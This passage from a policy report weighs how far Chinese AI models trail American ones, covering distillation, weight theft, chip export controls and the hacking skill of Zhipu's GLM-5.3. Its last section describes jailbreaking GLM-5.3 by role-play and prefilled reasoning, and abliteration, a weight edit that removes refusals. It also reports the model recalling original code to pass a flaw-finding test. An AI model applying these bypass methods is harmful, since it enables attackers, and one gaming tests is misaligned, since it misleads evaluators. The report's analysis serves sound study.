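A few months is a substantial part of such a short lag, but it is much less than a reader would expect if they took the committees' finding to mean that Chinese laboratories could not build good models on their own.

### Whether developers can stop it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning, using automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic bans or limits the accounts of persistent offenders and charges them for requests it blocks. The filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

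If the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba fell by the same proportion, there would still be between 1.5 million and 15 million over three months. The upper figure is more than the total Anthropic had attributed to MiniMax by February. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, and it has said the new measures may not last. Chinese developers keep the material they collected earlier, so any effect on their models may not appear until well into 2027.

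Resellers are a harder problem. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), the security writer Tom Uren describes a grey market that sells access to American models inside China, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the official price. Students, professors and programmers pay for most kinds of use, and some resellers sell logs of these customers' conversations to Chinese model developers. The market would therefore survive even if no laboratory ordered a distillation campaign. Uren expects it to adapt to anything short of an outright ban on access, and he doubts that Washington would risk its wider relationship with China to punish the companies involved.

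Some defences have worked so far. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, its strongest generally available model, and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the top model of another American laboratory, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Protecting one model well gains the United States little time if a competitor sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

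Anthropic has seen no attempts against its Mythos models, which only approved institutions can use. Yet the House committees cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that comparison is right, Zhipu matched this one skill without apparent access to Mythos Preview, and restricting access delayed it by about five months.

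### Theft of weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, identified 38 ways in which an attacker might steal a model's weights and proposed five levels of security to prevent it. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
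| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

For SL5, the top security level, RAND imagined an attacker with about a thousand experts, several years and a budget of up to a billion dollars. It concluded that no developer could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

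When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new protections should stop sophisticated criminals, but it excluded the most capable state attackers from their scope. No leading developer is known to have claimed since then that it could stop a determined operation by a major intelligence service. Zuckerberg's argument that China would steal closed models anyway is therefore hard to rule out.

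The confirmed cases are less serious. *The New York Times* reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese firms. He did not take model weights. In early 2024 someone at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an older, unpublished model to the public rather than to a government.

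This record is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A state that had stolen Claude's weights would want to hide the theft from Anthropic, and could use the model on closed networks without publishing anything. But Alibaba would have had little reason to run its campaign if it already had the weights, so any theft has probably not reached China's leading commercial laboratories.

### What the two routes leave of a restriction

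Distillation makes a release restriction less effective, but not pointless. Publishing the weights gives every state the complete model on the first day, and anyone can then distil it without a provider monitoring them. A rival that can only query a closed service gets an imitation some months later. Theft would eliminate that delay, but only for the state that stole the weights and only for that model. Nobody knows how likely theft is, so any estimate of how long a restriction delays a rival has to assume that the weights stay secure.

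Closing off distillation would make a restriction on the strongest models more valuable. If Khan is right, the delay for a closed frontier model, now three to six months, could nearly double. An American company that then published a model of the same quality would undo much of the gain, since Chinese laboratories could train on its answers freely. At present no American company publishes a model that good. Blocking the release of Amazon's Ergo would deprive Chinese developers of a weaker teacher model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which they can already download.

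Better defences would also push Chinese laboratories to learn the expensive parts of training themselves, as ByteDance has chosen to do. Zhang accepts a longer lag now because he hopes to get ahead eventually, and he thinks distillation would make that difficult.

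## How far Kimi K3 and other Chinese models trail

Chinese companies can now train models about as good as the best American models from four to eight months earlier. Estimates of the lag differ because researchers use different tests. The shortest estimates rely heavily on public tests, which tend to make Chinese models look better than they are. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, nearly matched the best American models on popular tests but was much weaker at hacking. A chip shortage probably explains much of the lag, and a rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 could lengthen it.

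### What Moonshot disclosed about K3

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach that size. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to 吕's *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

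Two changes to the architecture make K3 more efficient. One reduces the memory and computing needed for long inputs, and the other lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports Moonshot's claim that these changes, together with a sparser design and better training methods, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous model. Outsiders would need Moonshot's training records to check that claim.

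Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, where the text came from or how it was collected, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model. The usual estimate of training compute depends on the number of tokens. If Moonshot used 15 trillion, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the main run took roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 30 trillion, it took twice that, or about half the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached, these runs would take 8 to 16 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million to $32 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding reinforcement learning, experiments and salaries.

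It is also unclear which chips trained K3. 吕 reports that Moonshot tested K3's skill at speeding up chip software on Nvidia H200s and on chips from other suppliers. Moonshot could have trained K3 on different chips.

### K3's scores against closed models

Moonshot said that K3 trailed the two leading American models of July overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its own figures put K3 slightly ahead on one programming test. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reports that K3 scored 77.8 on that test, Program Bench, compared with 76.8 for Fable 5 and 77.6 for Sol. On DeepSWE, another programming test, K3 scored 67.5, Fable 5 scored 70.0 and Sol scored 73.0. Safeguards may have lowered the American models' scores, because Fable 5 sometimes hands a request to another model and Sol restricts some answers about hacking.

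Outside testers mostly agreed. According to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026), the testing company Vals AI placed K3 second, behind Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis considered it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so by that comparison K3 was twelve weeks behind.

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models, though 吕 puts it fourth in July. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

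K3 looked much weaker when two governments tested its hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) gave it a simulated company network to attack for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable American models.

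The institutes also tested whether the models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 never did. K3's one complete attack on the simulated network still suggests that it could compromise a small, poorly defended company if given initial access, though the simulated network had no defenders, which made the attack easier than usual.

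The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 was weak at mathematics as well as hacking, and suggests that distillation might explain both. Moonshot might also have left hacking material out of the training data, as it says it did for K3.1 Pro, but that would not explain the weakness at mathematics.

### How researchers compute a lag

Most estimates of a lag rest on the same procedure. Researchers give every model a score, take a Chinese or open model, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases:

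lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores on difficult public tests. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published on 16 June 2026, scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 was still nine points below Fable 5, the best closed model at the time.

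On its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap varies by model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The scores are imprecise, and Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159.

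The browser maker Mozilla used data from the research group METR to compare models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the study as partly advocacy, but the result is close to Epoch's.

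UK AISI looked only at hacking and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The lag was smaller on short, narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On long attacks against simulated networks, it performed like Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

CAISI's method comes from the design of school examinations, where a hard question says more about a strong student than an easy one does. It gives each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

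p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full record of successes and failures, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

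CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method on the model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before.

| Measured by | Basis | Model that trails | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | Best open models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
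| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Public and private tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Public and private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Three of the rows are for GLM-5.2, with lags from 3.4 to almost seven months, so much of the disagreement comes from the tests rather than from differences between Chinese companies. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones on all of these measures. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations kept finding China behind throughout the past year, while people in Washington kept describing it as catching up.

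Scores from different months can mislead. K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in November. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because Moonshot's model had got worse. According to Tom's Hardware, the new tests include one that measures how often a model invents facts, on which Chinese models do relatively badly.

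### Why public tests can understate the lag

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. The two sets of results agree on well-known tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 also did well on public programming tests but scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

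Several factors likely explain this. Public questions and their answers circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. A company that wants a good launch will prepare its model for the tests that customers look at, and it can choose which results to publish. Strong models also score near the maximum on older tests, so those tests barely separate them. On one school mathematics contest in CAISI's set, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

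*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Its writers run one of the private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a similar result on a test too unusual for anyone to train for, with a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) put GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next release, six to seven months behind at hacking.

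Private tests can also exaggerate a lag. Testers who don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese company may run its model through another host, and that host may set it up badly. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own rented machines and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It also chose its tests before seeing the results. Its longer estimates of the lag in general ability are therefore more believable than the developers' claims, although six and eight months are still estimates for two particular models.

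### Lag behind what, and from when

The lag is usually measured by looking back from an open model to an older closed one. Judging a restriction instead requires knowing how long a rival must wait after a particular American model comes out. The two measures can differ because models improve in jumps. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index in August 2025. Moonshot's K2.5 was still slightly below that in January 2026, and K2.6 passed it in April, more than eight months after GPT-5's release. Looking back from K2.6 to Gemini 3 Pro gives only five months. *How far behind are open models?* describes a related difficulty in dating the gap. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but it is unclear which date that figure applies to.

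The lag of open models behind closed ones also differs from the lag of Chinese models behind the best American ones. The first includes open models from any country, and the second includes closed Chinese models as well as open ones. The two lags were probably very close in April 2026, because Moonshot's open K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's index than Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a hosted service.

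In July 2024, the best open model was Meta's Llama 3.1, so the open-model lag was a poor measure of what China could train. It would be a poor measure again if an American company published a model better than K3.1 Pro, because the lag would shrink without Chinese engineers getting any better at training. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the open-model lag would grow without any change in the Chinese lag.

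All these figures are based on release dates, and developers on both sides may have better unreleased models. Anthropic, for instance, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. The model scored 80% on PortBench, almost twice GLM-5.2's score.

### How Chinese companies get chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The first rules let Nvidia sell the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the 2023 rules judged chips by how much computing they do for their size instead of by the speed of their connections. The 2023 rules also added restrictions on the machines China would need to make advanced chips itself.

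Chinese developers have had four ways round the shortage.

- **Chinese chips.** DeepSeek is trying to move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and is rewriting its software to suit them. In July Yicai described 2026 as the year when Chinese companies began mass-producing "supernodes", large groups of chips that work as a single machine.
- **Permitted imports.** In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government got a quarter of the revenue. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which is particularly useful for running large models.
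- **Smuggling.** Traders can import chips into a third country and send them on to China. This is hard to measure, since everyone involved has reason to hide it.
- **Renting.** A Chinese company could use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, without importing anything.

Renting AI chips became popular because it seemed legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while direct sales to China fell. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but a company that could rent them openly had less need to smuggle them.

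The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as a "total processing performance" of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's top speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. That is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

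Based on the earlier guesses about its training data, K3's main training run would have taken between 14 months and almost two and a half years on 750 H100s. DeepSeek used nearly three times as many chips for V3. A company could not avoid the limit by splitting a training run between several sites, because the limit applies to linked data centres together. It might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites to serve separate groups of customers.

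The rule also closes some indirect routes. It covers a foreign company that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exports to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries now need a licence too, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for American companies that report monthly.

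It is too early to tell how the rule has affected Chinese models. It took effect on 19 November and gives existing providers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Its legal basis is open to challenge. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. The department now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

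### Chips for training and chips for users

Training a large model takes thousands of similar chips with fast connections in one place, for weeks or months. Once trained, the model can serve users from many smaller groups of chips, since each group runs its own copy. The group size depends on the model. Mozilla's setup for K3 uses at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware, although eight of Nvidia's newest are enough to start it.

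Serving a model can easily use more computing than training it. Processing a token for a user takes about a third of the computing that training on one does. Once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, serving has used as much computing as the main training run. A successful product adds to that total every day.

Moonshot evidently had enough chips to train K3, a model near the frontier, but too few to serve everyone who wanted to use it. Yicai reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July, three days after the launch, because it was short of computing power. K3 was also expensive by Chinese standards, at $15 per million output tokens. That price is consistent with a chip shortage, though a model of this size is expensive to run anyway.

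A shortage of this kind hurts a company more than an army. The PLA could run K3 for several thousand staff on a tiny fraction of the chips that Moonshot needs to serve the public. But when Moonshot loses subscriptions, it has less money for its next model, and it needs the same chips both to serve customers and to generate the practice answers used in reinforcement learning.

### Do the controls hold China back or push it to substitute?

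80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that limited access to chips holds China back. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and that Chinese models trail by six and a half months. The puzzle is why such a large difference in computing power produces such a short lag.

A model takes less compute to match once it exists, which partly explains how Chinese developers stay close with fewer chips. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about eleven times as much, though it calls the second figure speculative. K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points below it. Methods had improved in the meantime, and Chinese developers could also learn from the outputs of American models. So a country with few chips can still reach a given level, but it tends to get there later. One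 would expect this pattern if the controls were causing a delay. A large difference in skill alone could also produce it, but the efficiency of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's designs makes that unlikely.

The recent shortages support the same conclusion. Moonshot halted subscriptions, Zhipu reportedly had delays, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare computing power. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as chip rental and distillation become harder, but nobody has yet measured a lag that long for the models of late 2026.

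Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build replacements. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had little reason to put up with Huawei's less familiar software when it could buy from Nvidia. Now DeepSeek is adapting to that software, and Zhipu's GLM-5 already runs on Huawei's chips. Once the software works well, customers may stay with Huawei even if Washington lifts the controls. Customers outside China take more of a risk, since the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

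Some of the evidence for substitution is weaker than it sounds. 吕 reports that K3, working alone for 48 hours, designed a small chip for running AI models, but the design was for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which was new in about 2008. China struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers, and better chip design does not solve that problem. It is also unclear how much of the move to Chinese chips was caused by the controls, because Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry before the controls began.

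Both effects can be real because they work at different speeds. A company that loses its rented chips this winter can't replace them with Huawei's Ascend chips that don't exist yet, so for the next year or two the controls probably slow Chinese developers more than they help them. After that, much depends on whether the restrictions on chip-making machines hold, because they keep Huawei from producing enough chips.

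## What American intelligence and security agencies say about open models

American officials often cite national security when they discuss open-weight models, but their public documents contain little evidence that American releases strengthen China. The intelligence community's annual threat assessments warn about China's AI ambitions as a whole. A September 2026 advisory from three security agencies deals with Chinese companies copying closed American models, and a House report that November deals mostly with American companies using Chinese models. The best evidence that a published model can be dangerous concerns hacking and comes from tests of a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

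### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

Each year ODNI publishes an unclassified summary of what the intelligence community considers the main threats to the United States. The community's rules for analytic writing give probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" and "probably" both mean a chance of about 55% to 80%, while "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Analysts use a separate scale of low, moderate and high confidence to describe how good their information is.

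According to Dawn, the agencies wrote in their 2025 assessment that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This was a judgement that the strategy existed, not that it would succeed. They thought it only likely that the PLA planned to use large language models for purposes such as producing false news stories, posing as other people and supporting networks used in attacks. That judgement did not specify which models the PLA would use.

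AI was much more prominent in the 2026 assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The analysts called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that China was using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread it at home and abroad.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In her prepared remarks, published by ODNI as *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she called China the "most capable competitor" in AI. She also said that AI could help design weapons and that armed forces had already used it to influence targeting. She attached no probability to these claims, but said that advances in AI would "likely" accelerate the threat from hacking.

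Gabbard did not mention open-weight models. Her one example of an AI-assisted attack was an extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One calls it "China-run", but she named no country in her prepared text. The details fit a case Anthropic disclosed that month, in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations. If it is the same case, the intelligence community's example involved a closed American model.

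None of these judgements distinguishes open models from closed ones. They are a reason to worry about China having good AI, but they don't help anyone decide whether Amazon or Meta should publish a particular model.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued their advisory on 8 September. They accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate and useful, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but they objected to companies using it to extract restricted capabilities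 from competitors.

The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they were more definite that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. According to KEYT, they based that conclusion on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Like Anthropic's request counts, however, the scale of a campaign is weak evidence of how much the models improved, which a Just Security article also describes as hard to measure from outside.

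The advisory is not mainly about open weights, although all six companies publish some. The agencies asked American developers to detect distillation, change how their models respond to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. All three measures protect models that developers host themselves.

The advisory does lend some indirect support to keeping the strongest models closed, since publishing one would spare Chinese companies this effort.

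### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, published their joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. The 50-page report is based on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and information from three American companies that use Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). It is a political document that draws on intelligence, and its findings don't have the standing of an intelligence community assessment.

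The committees say much more about open weights than the intelligence agencies do, but their five findings are about Chinese models. They found that these models are already common in American business, that customers choose them for price and flexibility, and that Beijing promotes them to make other countries dependent. They stated most of this as fact, without giving a level of confidence. The fifth finding, which is more guarded, is that risks are growing as Chinese models improve and that the models' behaviour may differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

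In the second finding, the committees complain that no American open-weight alternative can compete on price and performance. They want more American open models, but restricting publication would produce fewer.

The report also has a classified annex. The claims in the public text have to be judged on the evidence the committees published, and the annex's existence doesn't make them more or less likely to be true.

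Officials and researchers have raised five main concerns about open models, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### Military gains for a rival

The first concern is that publishing a model makes a rival's armed forces more capable. The intelligence community's evidence is its 2025 judgement about the PLA's plans. The House committees add the PLA's purchase requests, which mostly name Chinese models, and an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for computer network operations.

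There is also a claim, made with "moderate confidence", that PLA visitors went to Zhipu. In intelligence writing, that phrase normally means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence. A visit would suggest that the PLA was interested in the company, but it would not show that Zhipu built anything for the PLA. The PLA could get GLM-5.3 without a visit, because anyone can download it.

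None of this evidence compares what the PLA can do with an American open model to what it could do without one, and that is its main weakness. CNAS argues that analysts should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. That is sensible advice for planning defences, since the existence of a better American model doesn't make a hospital any safer from a Chinese one. But whether to withhold an American model depends on what China would lack without it.

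### Attacks by third parties and the case of GLM-5.3

The second concern is that criminals and small hacking groups will use published models. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced on 14 August 2026, has become the main example of this danger. Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

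The House report presents two findings about GLM-5.3 side by side, but they rest on different comparisons. In the first, an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. This compares it only with other open-weight models, so it does not show how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed ones.

The second finding comes from Anthropic, an American developer that the committees do not name in their foreword. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. They concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants, on its own.

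Their main test was ExploitBench, the set of known Chrome flaws that the British and American institutes had used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. On a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on both tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

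The model is further behind in Zhipu's own figures because Zhipu compared it with the newer Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the scores.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed Anthropic model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Chrome exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| Full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
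| ExploitBench overall score | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Zhipu |
| ExploitGym tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Zhipu |

GLM-5.3's overall ExploitBench score is much higher than its rate of complete exploits, probably because the overall score includes credit for intermediate steps. CAISI tracks several milestones toward a working exploit, and Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same benchmark without ever reaching the final milestone. Headlines that quote the overall score can make a model sound more dangerous than it is.

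Anthropic's researchers also used the model on real software. In one session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. Building it took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

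Anthropic competes with Zhipu and is preparing to sell shares to the public, Tom's Hardware notes. The article also objects that the full GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power to run, which would keep it out of reach of many criminals. That objection is fair for the full model but applies less to Flash, which is lighter. A criminal could also rent the hardware or use someone else's.

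Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a real advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security-testing company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

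Irregular also found a reason to be careful with such scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed the original code from memory and could find the flaw by comparing the two versions. This method would not work on private software the model had never seen. Irregular had observed the same thing in closed models, so the finding weakens absolute claims about hacking ability more than comparisons between models.

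The House committees concluded from GLM-5.3 that people can no longer assume Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The evidence does not quite show that, because the lag is about the same as before. GLM-5.3 matched a model that was about five months old, and Lee and Barry put it six to seven months behind on hacking overall. But that lag no longer gives much protection, because a model from five or six months ago can now build exploits on its own.

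### The South Korean bank breaches

The committees describe South Korea as an early warning of what open models make possible. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The committees write that the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Security staff use such tools to look for weaknesses in their own networks, but attackers can use them too.

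This would be more direct evidence of harm than any laboratory test, but the committees' account is second-hand, since they credit "public reports" for it. The account doesn't establish how much the model contributed, and a skilled attacker might have broken in with older tools. It is also unclear whether the attacker downloaded the model, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet. If the attacker used that service, the case is more relevant to DeepSeek's supervision of its customers than to open weights.

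American release policy would not have affected the part of the attack that the committees describe, because the tool and the model were both Chinese.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo that training. In its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open models, but said that anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

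Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method. A deceptive prompt asking the model to play an autonomous attacker worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, so that it continued as if it had already agreed, worked 92% of the time.

A third method, called abliteration, changes the weights. In its usual form, a researcher runs the model on requests that it refuses and on similar ones that it accepts, and records the numbers inside the network each time. Subtracting the average of one set from the average of the other gives a direction, r, that tracks refusal. The researcher scales r to length one and removes it from each table of weights, W, that could write along that direction:

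W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The altered model can no longer easily represent the decision to refuse, but it mostly keeps its other abilities. After Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 this way, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests. The method requires no retraining, so the House committees' estimate that someone could remove the safeguards for "a few thousand dollars" of computing is plausible and may be high.

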